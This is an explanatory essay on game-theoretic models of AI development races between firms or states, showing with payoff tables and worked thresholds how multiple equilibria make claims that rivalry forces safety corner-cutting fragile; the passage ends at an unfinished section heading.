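# How fragile AI race model conclusions are to multiple equilibria and to the choice among them

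## What do AI race models claim, and what does it mean for one to have several equilibria?

An AI race model is a mathematical game in which AI companies, or the states behind them, develop a powerful technology and must trade speed against safety. Speed improves a developer's chance of arriving first and taking the larger reward, but it also makes an accident more likely. Depending on the model, an accident ruins only the careless developer or everyone. The modeller specifies what each player would gain from every combination of choices, then works out which combinations self-interested players would stick to.

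Many of these models lead to the same claim: rivalry makes developers cut corners, meaning that they choose less safety than they would jointly prefer in order to get or stay ahead. Each developer fears that a rival will press ahead if it slows down, so it keeps going. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, trace versions of this argument through a decade of formal work, though in *To regulate or not* (2019), an early model of the race, private and common interests conflict only under specific conditions. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, name the same fear as an obstacle to "pacing the frontier", the proposal to slow AI capabilities until safety research and institutions catch up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, advocated pacing in September 2026, and the heads of several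 other AI firms soon backed him. If the claim about rivalry holds without exception, such appeals for voluntary restraint will probably fail.

### Two payoff tables

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. It is the standard test of whether players would stick to a combination of choices. An equilibrium can be bad for every player. The definition also doesn't specify how players reach an equilibrium, which matters a good deal when a game has more than one.

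A simplified form of Fernández Domingos and Han's race shows both situations. Two firms compete for a prize of 100 in a race that lasts nine rounds on average. A firm advances one step a round if it develops safely and one and a half if it develops unsafely. It also earns income each round, and unsafe work earns more. Each firm chooses once, for the whole race, to be Safe or Unsafe. Two Safe firms tie, split the prize and earn 1 a round, so each ends with 50 + 9 = 59. A Safe firm facing an Unsafe one loses the race and keeps only its income of 9 × 0.6 = 5.4, while its rival gets 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6. Two Unsafe firms would get 50 + 9 × 2 = 68 each. But an Unsafe firm loses everything with probability p, so its expected payoff is 121.6(1 − p) against a Safe rival and 68(1 − p) against an Unsafe one.

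With p = 0.45 the payoffs are as follows, the row firm's first in each cell.

| p = 0.45 | Rival Safe | Rival Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 59, 59 | 5.4, 66.9 |
| **Unsafe** | 66.9, 5.4 | 37.4, 37.4 |

If its rival is Safe, a firm gets 66.9 by playing Unsafe and 59 by playing Safe. If its rival is Unsafe, it gets 37.4 by playing Unsafe and 5.4 by playing Safe. Unsafe is better either way, so the only equilibrium is for both firms to play Unsafe. Each then gets 37.4, although each would get 59 if both played Safe. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the simplest form of the common claim.

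Now raise p to 0.75 and leave everything else alone.

| p = 0.75 | Rival Safe | Rival Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 59, 59 | 5.4, 30.4 |
| **Unsafe** | 30.4, 5.4 | 17, 17 |

A firm now does best by matching its rival. Against a Safe rival, Safe yields 59 and Unsafe yields 30.4, while against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe yields 17 and Safe yields 5.4. Mutual safety and mutual corner-cutting are therefore both equilibria. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Having more than one equilibrium at the same parameter values is called multiplicity. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each firm picks at random, choosing Safe 29 percent of the time, but it is unstable because a slight shift in either direction sends both firms to one of the other two.

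The prize and the penalty for coming second are the same at p = 0.75 as at p = 0.45, so the rivalry is equally strong. The claim that rivalry makes firms cut corners can be proved for the prisoner's dilemma, but in the stag hunt cutting corners is only one possible outcome.

### Why the label matters

People have argued for years, mostly online, about which of these games the real AI race resembles. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control arrangement for superintelligence looked extremely unstable because the incentive to break out would be too great. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that mutual deterrence fails unless the chance of AI doom is far above 50 percent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, quotes both men and responds with a small model.

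In that model, two sides each choose to build superintelligence or to pause. If both pause, each gets a payoff of zero. A side that builds alone gains W if it keeps control of its AI, but with probability q it loses control and both sides lose D. The expected payoff from breaking a mutual pause is therefore (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 10 percent if D is nine times W, and 1 percent if D is 99 times W. Ash's 50 percent is right only if D equals W. Above the threshold, mutual pausing is an equilibrium and the game is a stag hunt.

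The algebra is sound, but people disagree about which payoffs to put into it. One commenter on the post objected that winning might be as good as disaster would be bad, for instance to a leader who expects advanced AI to save them from dying of old age. The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma as long as both players believe they can race and win, but concedes that the payoffs move towards those of a stag hunt if racers expect to lose control of what they build. The game therefore depends on the payoffs decision-makers believe they face, and safety research can change it by changing those beliefs.

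The post's title can also mislead in the opposite direction. In its model, mutual building remains an equilibrium at every q short of certainty, because if the other side is building, the danger already exists and staying out only forfeits the chance of winning. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) made a similar point with a toy game in which, at a 50 percent chance of doom, each player wants to do whatever the other is doing. Watching the players also doesn't reveal which game they are in. Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) separates the fact that people are racing from the question of whether racing is in their selfish interest. Two Unsafe firms look the same from outside at p = 0.45 and at p = 0.75, but only at p = 0.75 could they stop without a change in their incentives.

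That difference changes the advice. At p = 0.45 a promise from the rival is useless, because a firm that is certain its rival will be Safe still gains 7.9 by going Unsafe. The payoffs have to change, for example through an expected penalty on unsafe work larger than 7.9. At p = 0.75 no penalty is necessary, but a firm needs some confidence in its rival. It should choose Safe whenever it puts the chance of a Safe rival above 29 percent. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this case for inspection in *The Manhattan Trap*, which considers a superintelligence race between states. They argue that if the race is a stag hunt (they say "trust dilemma"), verification can be far from perfect and still be enough. How far from perfect depends on the numbers. At p = 0.55 the Safe/Unsafe race is still a stag hunt, but a firm needs to be about 85 percent sure that its rival will be Safe.

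Regulators may also need both remedies. At p = 0.45, an expected penalty of 10 makes mutual safety an equilibrium, but mutual corner-cutting remains one too unless the penalty exceeds 32. An expected penalty of 10 would therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and regulators would still need to persuade each firm that the other had changed course. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive both games from one model and note that in either game a country will want to accelerate if it believes its rival will.

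### Equilibria in games that take time

A payoff table leaves a firm no chance to watch its rival and react. Models that do allow this need a few more terms.

The state of a game is the set of facts on which future payoffs depend. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it consists of the capability each firm has reached and the level of capability that current safety work can handle. A Markov strategy depends only on the state, not on how the players reached it. A Markov perfect equilibrium (MPE) is a set of such strategies that is optimal for every player in every state, including states the players never reach. For example, both firms developing at full speed in every state is an MPE of this model when the risk of disaster is low.

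In a subgame perfect equilibrium (SPE), each firm's strategy is optimal after every history, given the other firms' strategies, and may depend on the whole past. "Stay safe until the rival cuts a corner, then cut corners for ever" depends on the past because a firm following it treats a rival who once cut a corner differently from one who never did, even if both now stand at the same point in the race. This strategy can be part of an SPE only if carrying out the threat would be in the firm's interest once the rival had cut a corner. Every MPE is also an SPE, but many SPEs are not Markov. Showing that racing is the only MPE therefore does not show that firms with memories must race.

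The equilibrium correspondence maps parameter values to the full set of equilibria at those values. Fernández Domingos and Han provide all the information needed to write it down for the Safe/Unsafe race.

| Chance p that an Unsafe firm loses everything | Equilibria | Better for both firms |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.132 | both Unsafe | both Unsafe |
| 0.132 to 0.515 | both Unsafe | both Safe |
| 0.515 to 0.921 | both Safe; both Unsafe; the unstable mixture | both Safe |
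| above 0.921 | both Safe | both Safe |

The common claim is true without qualification only when p is between 0.132 and 0.515. When p is below 0.132, the firms are unsafe but not cutting corners in the sense defined above, because they jointly prefer to be unsafe.

Equilibrium selection means any rule, argument or process that singles out one equilibrium among several. For example, assuming that firms will settle on the equilibrium that is better for both selects mutual safety at p = 0.75. Other rules can select a different equilibrium. One is risk dominance, which picks the action that is best for a firm whose rival is equally likely to take either action. A modeller who computes one equilibrium and reports its properties has also made a selection, possibly without noticing. This produces a single-equilibrium result, meaning a conclusion drawn from one equilibrium without showing either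 that it is the only one or that the others lead to the same conclusion.

### Three ways for a conclusion to be fragile

A conclusion is fragile to multiplicity if another equilibrium at the same parameters contradicts it. At p = 0.75, "these firms will cut corners" is true in one equilibrium and false in another, and measuring p more precisely won't settle which one occurs. Fudenberg and Koh's model also has conflicting equilibria at intermediate levels of disaster risk. In one MPE both firms race at full speed, and in another the leading firm holds back so that safety can keep up.

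Fragility to parameters is a different problem, in which a small change in some number removes the equilibrium that the conclusion depends on. Mutual safety is an equilibrium at p = 0.52, because a firm that breaks it gets 58.4 instead of 59. At p = 0.51 the same deviation yields 59.6, so mutual safety is no longer an equilibrium. Nobody knows the risk of an AI disaster to within one percentage point, so a forecast of voluntary restraint that relied on p = 0.52 would be of very little use. Better measurement would help with this kind of fragility, at least in principle.

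A conclusion can also be fragile to the choice of model, because a richer description of the race can change the set of equilibria even when the parameters stay the same. Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies to their own two-strategy game. Both copy the rival's last move, but one starts Safe and the other starts Unsafe. In this version, the chance of losing everything grows with the share of rounds a firm plays Unsafe, up to the maximum p. "Always Safe" is then no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels they study (0.1, 0.6 and 0.9). Against an always-Safe rival, a copier that starts Unsafe gets half a step ahead in the first round and plays Safe from then on. It wins the whole prize, and in a nine-round race it bears only a ninth of the maximum risk.

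How adding strategies with a little memory changes the forecast depends on p. At p = 0.6, mutual safety is an equilibrium of the two-strategy game, but in every equilibrium of the four-strategy game both firms are Unsafe throughout. At p = 0.9, mutual corner-cutting is still an equilibrium of the two-strategy game, but the four-strategy game has only one equilibrium, in which both firms start Safe, copy each other, and so stay Safe to the end. Letting firms leave or join the race changes the players as well as their strategies, and a table for two fixed firms does not show which equilibria would survive that change.

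## Which one-shot race models have a single equilibrium, and which have several?

In a one-shot race model, each developer makes one lasting choice, such as a level of safety or a share of computing power, before seeing what its rivals choose. Such games are easier to search for further equilibria than games that unfold over time, but modellers differ widely in how thoroughly they search. Some prove that no other equilibrium exists. Others rule out only other symmetric equilibria, in which all players use the same strategy, or only other pure ones, in which nobody picks at random. A modeller who looks only for symmetric equilibria will miss any in which the leader is careful and the laggard reckless.

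### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

Much of the formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team has some capability x and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so it performs at x − s, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is the enmity between the teams, so at e = 1 losing to a safe winner is as bad as a disaster.

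Their most surprising result is that more information can increase the risk of disaster. Take two teams with e = 1 whose capabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose full safety and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own, a team with capability x chooses safety x/2, and the risk is 33 percent. If both capabilities are public, the leader can choose a safety level only as high as its lead, so closely matched teams take almost no precautions and the overall risk rises to 42 percent.

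Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, showed how much of this depends on the rule that the best performer always wins. (A later version appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2024, with the first author as Emery-Xu.) In their model, a lead only improves a team's odds. A performance lead of k multiplies the odds of winning by exp(mk), where m is the decisiveness of the race. As m goes to infinity, the model approaches the original one. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information only if m is above about 6, at which point a lead of 0.1 gives odds of roughly 1.8 to 1. In less decisive races, private information is more dangerous, because teams that would stop cutting corners if they knew they were far apart never find out.

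They also drop the assumption that only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. Over the range they consider plausible, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety level has a larger effect on the risk of disaster. This is because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take fewer precautions, and because each team can now free-ride on the other's precautions.

Emery and colleagues prove that there is exactly one pure equilibrium for every positive m with public information, and exactly one symmetric equilibrium when nobody knows any capabilities. With private information, they prove that a symmetric pure equilibrium exists, but not that it is the only one, and they study that equilibrium. The comparison between public and private information therefore uses the only pure equilibrium of the public-information game and an equilibrium of the private-information game that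 may not be the only one.

The randomness they added also selects one of the original race's many equilibria. Suppose both capabilities are public, e is 0.5, the leader is 0.2 ahead and ties go to the leader. Then any safety level from 0.2 to 0.4 for the leader can be part of an equilibrium, with the laggard matching the leader's performance exactly. The laggard loses in all of these equilibria, so it gains nothing by choosing a little more or less safety, but its choice determines how much safety the leader must give up to win. The risk of disaster can therefore be anywhere from 60 to 80 percent. As m grows without limit, the equilibrium of the noisy race approaches the safest of these, which has a risk of 60 percent and is the one Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman use in their model.

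### Does a larger number of rivals make a race more dangerous?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous.

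The model also has a critical market size. Reaching AGI has a positive expected payoff when there are fewer firms than this and a negative one when there are more, but firms race even when it is negative. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. Mutual building remained an equilibrium in the previous section's build-or-pause game for the same reason. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe changes sign at the critical size, and in markets with few firms the extra resources can make development safer.

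This explanation assumes that the rivals are racing. The paper's abstract refers to "the equilibrium allocation between speed and safety" but does not claim that it is unique. If firms are free to stop, a general halt could also be an equilibrium, depending on what a single firm would gain by developing alone. With no rivals to outrun, that firm could put nearly all its resources into safety. A general halt would be an equilibrium if even the most careful development had a negative expected payoff, just as mutual pausing can be in the build-or-pause game, but a positive expected payoff would lead the firm to develop. So the result that firms race towards something they expect to be bad for them could hold in one equilibrium and fail in another.

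In Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research, and keeps to it. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, while a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the accumulated hazard by at least

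Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. With three labs and Gan's numbers this comes to 8.3 percent a month, of which competition for the prize accounts for 7.5. If the labs set one common pace to maximise their joint payoff, they would accept a month of delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent. The racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The common pace takes 69 months and carries a 6 percent chance. These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates, since Gan chose κ so that three labs would race at exactly that speed.

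Adding labs raises the risk here as well. Two labs devote 11 percent of their computing power to capability research and run a 53 percent risk of catastrophe. With four labs, the share reaches its ceiling of 95 percent and the risk rises to 81 percent. This calculation assumes that when all labs choose the same research share, the industry's total hazard doesn't depend on how many labs there are, so each new lab reduces the part of the danger that the others take into account. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, research shares can fall as labs join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan computed, from one lab to five.

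Gan considers only symmetric equilibria, checks each one numerically, and notes that these checks do not prove global uniqueness. The condition for an equilibrium has a single solution if the value of a month's delay rises steadily with the research share. It does so with the baseline numbers, but not if the period of rapid progress is short or safety research is unproductive. If the value rises and then falls, the condition can have two solutions. Racing at the 95 percent ceiling and a much slower race can then both pass the local test, so finding one does not rule out the other. When Gan halved the productivity of safety research, the search found no symmetric equilibrium.

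### When the most reckless player sets the risk

Mattias Polborn, a co-author of the fragmentation paper, had reached the opposite conclusion about the number of players a year earlier. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), each of N players chooses how loosely to restrain its own version of a technology. If the loosest version exceeds an unknown threshold, a catastrophe occurs and every player loses 1. Otherwise, the players compete for a prize worth π. A player who chooses looseness x wins with a probability proportional to x^α, so when α is high, a small advantage in x usually decides the contest.

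Only the loosest player affects the risk, so a stricter player can match the loosest and improve its odds of winning without adding danger. In every pure equilibrium, therefore, all players choose the same level of restraint, even if some want the prize much more than others. Maximal recklessness is always an equilibrium, because when everyone else has dropped all restraint, a player that keeps some lowers its own odds of winning without reducing the risk.

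Safer equilibria may exist alongside this one, and Polborn's result about the number of players applies to the safest. In his numerical example, risk rises in proportion to looseness, π is 0.1 and α is 3. The chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is 6.7 percent with two players and 2.6 percent with ten. Polborn argues that two players are the worst case because an extra competitor makes a slightly looser design less likely to beat everybody, while a catastrophe is just as bad for a player however many others it kills.

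But in this example, every common safety level looser than the safest equilibrium is also an equilibrium, because a player who loosened further would lose more from the added risk than it would gain in its odds of winning. If dropping all restraint would mean a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, the equilibria cover every risk from 6.7 to 50 percent with two players, and from 2.6 to 50 percent with ten. Adding players therefore reduces the risk in the safest equilibrium but not in the riskiest.

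Polborn gives two reasons to expect the best equilibrium. The first is the economist Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 argument that players in games of this type naturally coordinate on it. The second is that only this equilibrium survives if the players move one after another. Both reasons concern which equilibrium gets selected, and the second changes the game. Polborn proves that there is a single equilibrium only when α is very high, and that equilibrium is maximal recklessness. In the two-player example, α would have to exceed 42. At that value, a player 10 percent looser than its rival would win with odds of about 55 to 1.

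The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues has the same feature in a simpler form. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x < 1/2. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the payoffs are as follows.

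| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 60, 60 | 36 − c, 84 − c |
| **Accelerate** | 84 − c, 36 − c | 60 − c, 60 − c |

A country gains 24 − c by accelerating against a cautious rival, or (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c in general. When c is below 24, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so mutual acceleration is the only equilibrium and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is above 24, mutual caution is an equilibrium too. The report's title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describes the game only when c is below 24.

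In the RAND game, mutual acceleration is an equilibrium however large c is. If its rival accelerates, a country gets 60 − c by accelerating and 36 − c by being cautious, so c does not affect which choice is better. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "cancellation effect" and uses it to argue that under certain conditions even an existential risk does not deter firms from racing. In the RAND game, however, c cancels only if the rival accelerates, and it counts in full if the rival is cautious. Cancellation therefore explains why racing can be an equilibrium, but showing that it is the only one takes a separate argument.

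The bad equilibrium is permanent because, in the model, one accelerating country creates as much risk as two. Abraham and colleagues point out that the game would change if two created more risk than one. In the example, mutual acceleration would no longer be an equilibrium if the second country to accelerate added more than 24 to the harm each side suffers.

They also consider countries that commit to a programme and earn interim returns from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Suppose c is 20, so that accelerating against a cautious rival still gains 4 in the basic game, and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round. Interim returns then last nine rounds on average. If a country with a cautious rival earns just 0.45 more a round at baseline than by accelerating, mutual caution becomes an equilibrium and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

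### When only the winner's choice sets the risk

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a moratorium on superintelligence could be in the interest of two rival states. Each state either pauses, which means maximum safety, or races with a 15 percent chance of losing control if it wins. Racing improves a state's odds of winning. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W. If control is lost, both states lose C, which can be larger than 1. As in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, only the winner's level of safety affects the risk.

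This gives a state a reason to pause even when its rival races, because there is no catastrophe if it wins despite its handicap. When C is large enough, that reason outweighs all others, so mutual racing stops being an equilibrium, unlike in the RAND game. The thresholds can be calculated from the formulas in the paper's appendix. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1), with technological uncertainty σ at 0.1, the lower of the two levels plotted in the paper, mutual racing is the only equilibrium if C is below 1.6, and mutual pausing is the only one if C is above 8.9. Between these values both are equilibria, and the authors call this region "Trust".

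Few people could say with confidence which side of these boundaries the world is on, and the boundaries also shift with σ. If σ is 0.2, there are two equilibria when C is between 0.8 and 2.2. A mutual pause is then an equilibrium when a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good (C = 1), whereas at σ = 0.1 the only equilibrium for that C is a race.

A gap between the two states matters even more. If the frontrunner would win 73 percent of the time when both make the same choice, the region with two equilibria at σ = 0.1 shrinks to values of C between 2.8 and 4.3. Once that chance exceeds about 79 percent, the region is replaced by one in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". At 88 percent, Subversion is the only equilibrium for any C between 1.4 and 3.6, so a modeller who assumed that both sides must make the same choice would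 find no equilibrium there. This model therefore has several equilibria only when the race is close, and much of the disagreement about how many the real race has may reflect different views of how close it is.

### The Safe/Unsafe race

In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, each firm bears only its own risk. Every round, the two firms divide an income of 4 in proportion to their speeds, and safe work costs a firm 1. Two Safe firms earn 2 − 1 = 1 each. When a Safe firm with speed 1 meets an Unsafe firm with speed 1.5, the Safe firm earns 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 and the Unsafe firm earns 2.4. Two Unsafe firms earn 2 each. Summing these earnings over an average of nine rounds and adding the prize of 100 gives the payoffs used in the previous section.

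The thresholds in that section's table follow from two comparisons. Mutual safety is an equilibrium if each firm's payoff of 59 is at least the 121.6(1 − p) it would get by going Unsafe alone, which requires p ≥ 1 − 59/121.6 ≈ 0.515. Mutual unsafety is an equilibrium if each firm's payoff of 68(1 − p) is at least the 5.4 it would get by going Safe alone, which requires p ≤ 1 − 5.4/68 ≈ 0.921. An equilibrium with one firm Safe and the other Unsafe would require p to be both below the lower threshold and above the upper one, which is impossible. So mutual unsafety is the only equilibrium below the lower threshold, both outcomes are equilibria between the two, and mutual safety is the only equilibrium above the upper one.

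The range with two equilibria is wide because the loser gets so little. A Safe firm facing an Unsafe rival gets only 5.4, so it prefers to switch to Unsafe even at a 90 percent risk of losing everything. If the losing firm kept 30 instead, mutual unsafety would stop being an equilibrium at p = 0.559, and the range would almost disappear.

Giving players a little memory does not eliminate multiple equilibria. When Fernández Domingos and Han add their two copying strategies, they find only one kind of outcome at each of the three risk levels they study, but the payoffs at other values of p allow more than one.

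A firm whose rival is always Unsafe can start Safe and then copy the rival's previous move. It falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there, so it can't win, but it also avoids the risk of losing everything, which in this game applies only to firms that win or tie. Its income is 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6, about three times what it would get by always being Safe. With this strategy available, both firms always being Unsafe is an equilibrium only if 68(1 − p) is at least 16.6, so it stops being one at p ≈ 0.76 instead of 0.921.

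Two copiers that both start Safe earn 59 each. At these risk levels, a firm's most profitable deviation is to start Unsafe and copy from then on, so the two firms take turns being Unsafe. The deviator wins if the race lasts an odd number of rounds, ties if it lasts an even number, and bears about half of the maximum risk. Its average payoff over the possible race lengths is roughly 91.8 − 50.2p, which is less than 59 when p exceeds about 0.65.

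With conditional strategies, the game still has both a safe and an unsafe equilibrium when p is between 0.65 and 0.76, but none of the paper's three risk levels falls in that interval. The game is still a stag hunt at p = 0.75, but only narrowly, because a firm facing an Unsafe rival gets 17 by being Unsafe and 16.6 otherwise. Adding the two strategies narrows the range of p with two equilibria to about a quarter of its former width. Adding more strategies, such as speeding up only after falling behind, could move the boundaries again. Fudenberg and Koh address this by letting strategies depend on the whole course of the race.

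### The assumption behind each result

The table sets each model's result beside its equilibria and the assumption that does most to produce it.

| Model | Main result | Equilibria | Assumption that delivers the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Public information can make a race more dangerous | With public information, a range of them if e is below 1 and ties go to the leader | The best performer always wins |
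| Emery and colleagues | Public information is more dangerous only in decisive races | Public: one pure equilibrium, proved. No information: one symmetric equilibrium, proved. Private: a symmetric one exists | Luck affects who wins |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More firms mean more speed and more risk; in large markets firms race at an expected loss | The abstract describes one and makes no claim of uniqueness | A fixed pool of resources; rivals race anyway |
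| Gan | Three labs race far faster than they would under a common rule | Symmetric ones only; numerical checks, no proof of uniqueness | The prize depends on relative arrival dates, and each lab counts only part of the hazard it adds |
| Polborn | Beyond two players, more competitors mean less recklessness | Maximal recklessness always, often with safer ones; unique only if α is high | Players settle on the best equilibrium |
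| Abraham and colleagues | Countries accelerate if the first-mover advantage outweighs the risk | One if c is low, two pure ones if c is high | One accelerating country causes all of the shared cost |
| Roussel and colleagues | A moratorium can be in both states' interest | One or two pure ones, depending on C, σ and the gap between the states | Only the winner's safety matters, and C can exceed the value of winning |
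| Safe/Unsafe race, two strategies | Both outcomes are possible for p from 0.515 to 0.921 | Complete list of pure equilibria | The loser gets almost nothing |
| Safe/Unsafe race, four strategies | Both outcomes are possible only for p from about 0.65 to 0.76 | At p = 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, only one kind of outcome | Firms can copy each other, and a firm that stays behind bears no risk |

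## What changes when rivals can watch and respond to each other?

A firm in a one-shot model cannot slow down, see whether its rival does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't. Proposals to pace frontier AI development rely on that kind of conditional restraint. Fudenberg and Koh allow for it in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where each firm sees how far the other has got and can change speed at any moment.

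### Racing, pacing and the effective hazard

Each of two firms chooses a development speed between 0 and 1. Its capability A is the running total of its past speeds, and the frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A disaster can occur only while the frontier is above the threshold. The rate at which disasters then occur, called the hazard, is either constant or grows with the gap between the frontier and the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until the threshold catches up.

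Before any disaster, firm i earns profit at the rate exp(αA_i − βA_j), where α > β > 0. Its own progress, A_i, raises its profit and its rival's progress, A_j, lowers it, but if both advance at full speed, both profits grow at the rate α − β. Development costs nothing, so the only reason to hold back is the risk of disaster. The firms discount the future at a rate r, which must exceed α − β for payoffs to stay finite.

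In the racing profile, both firms develop at full speed in every state. The pacing profile is more complicated because a Markov strategy needs an instruction for every state:

- Firms that are level with each other and exactly at the threshold both develop at speed g.
- Level firms below the threshold race up to it. If they are slightly above it they pause until safety arrives, and if they are far above it they race.
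- A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader does whatever is best for it given that. This may mean waiting.

Let P be the value to each firm of pacing for ever from a tie at the threshold, and R the value of racing for ever from the same point, both measured per unit of current profit. Pacing firms face no danger and their profits grow at g(α − β), so

P = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

Racing firms' profits grow faster, but the firms pull away from safety and the hazard may change as they go. Fudenberg and Koh condense all of this into one number, the effective hazard h, which is the constant hazard that would make the race worth exactly as much as it really is:

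R = 1/(r − (α − β) + h).

In their first theorem, the Markov perfect equilibria (MPEs) depend on the size of h. If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an MPE, and no MPE has tied firms pacing along the threshold forever. If h is from (1 − g)(α − β) up to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both MPEs. If h is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an MPE and racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the point where P equals R. From a tie at the threshold, a firm can secure at least R by racing, whatever its rival does. The racing firm sets the frontier, so the danger is the same as in a joint race, and a slower rival only adds to the firm's profits. So if R is larger than P, neither firm will keep pacing.

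The upper cutoff depends on a leader's choice. A leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, but a firm that is level with a racing rival cannot, because the rival's capability then sets the frontier. If a leader at the threshold drops to speed g while its rival races, there is no danger until the rival draws level, but the leader's profits grow by only gα − β instead of α − β. Slowing down is worthwhile for the leader when h is above (1 − g)α.

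Two tied firms that race at the same speed never reach a state in which one leads, so racing from a tie remains a Nash equilibrium however high the hazard is. Above the upper cutoff, it fails to be an MPE only because an MPE requires optimal play even in states that never occur.

### The same slowdown with two endings

With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table gives payoffs for one effective hazard in each region. In the fourth column, a leader at the threshold with a lead of 0.1 lets its rival catch up, and the rival never stops racing.

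| Effective hazard | Both pace | Both race | Leader slows alone | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.389 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.340 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.322 | Pacing |

Fudenberg and Koh use the middle row as their example, where the leader earns about 35 percent more than its rival. If the leader races, it gets 0.3448. If it slows to speed g instead, the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the former leader has to race too, so it has given up its lead for a short period of safety and ends up with 0.3396. But if the rival also slows down on reaching the threshold, as it does in the pacing profile, slowing down gives the leader 0.370. Slowing down therefore lowers the leader's payoff in one equilibrium and raises it in the other, and the only difference is what the leader expects to happen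 once the rival catches up.

The difference is much larger for everyone else. Firms that start at the threshold and pace never cause a disaster. If they race, the hazard never returns to zero, so a disaster is certain to happen eventually. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, where the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above safety, racing leads to a disaster within one unit of time with a probability of about 80 percent.

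Even in the pacing equilibrium, firms pace only if they start close enough to safety. With a constant hazard of 0.9, tied firms more than about 0.06 above the threshold race for ever because they would lose too much by waiting for safety. Two racing firms cover that distance in about 0.12 units of time. A large lead can also prevent pacing. A leader at the threshold that is more than 0.29 ahead, and so earns more than about 2.4 times its rival's profit, would rather race for ever than wait for a rival that is willing to pace.

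The abstract describes the outer regions as ones where "only racing is an equilibrium" and "only pacing survives". The theorem is a little weaker. At low hazard, it rules out permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold, but not every kind of temporary restraint. At high hazard, it rules out an equilibrium with racing in every state, but leaves open whether other MPEs include some dangerous development. Fudenberg and Koh compare two profiles and do not list all the MPEs.

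Fudenberg and Koh also make a less obvious choice in how they define play. Suppose that each firm's strategy is to pace when its capability equals the threshold and to race otherwise. If two firms race up to the threshold from below, these strategies allow them either to stay there or to pass straight through, since a single instant at the slower speed has no effect on capability. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm value a pair of strategies by the best path the pair allows, and they count a path as an equilibrium outcome only if it is best for both firms. This is an optimistic form of selection, but among paths rather than equilibria.

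### Why faster safety progress may not end the race

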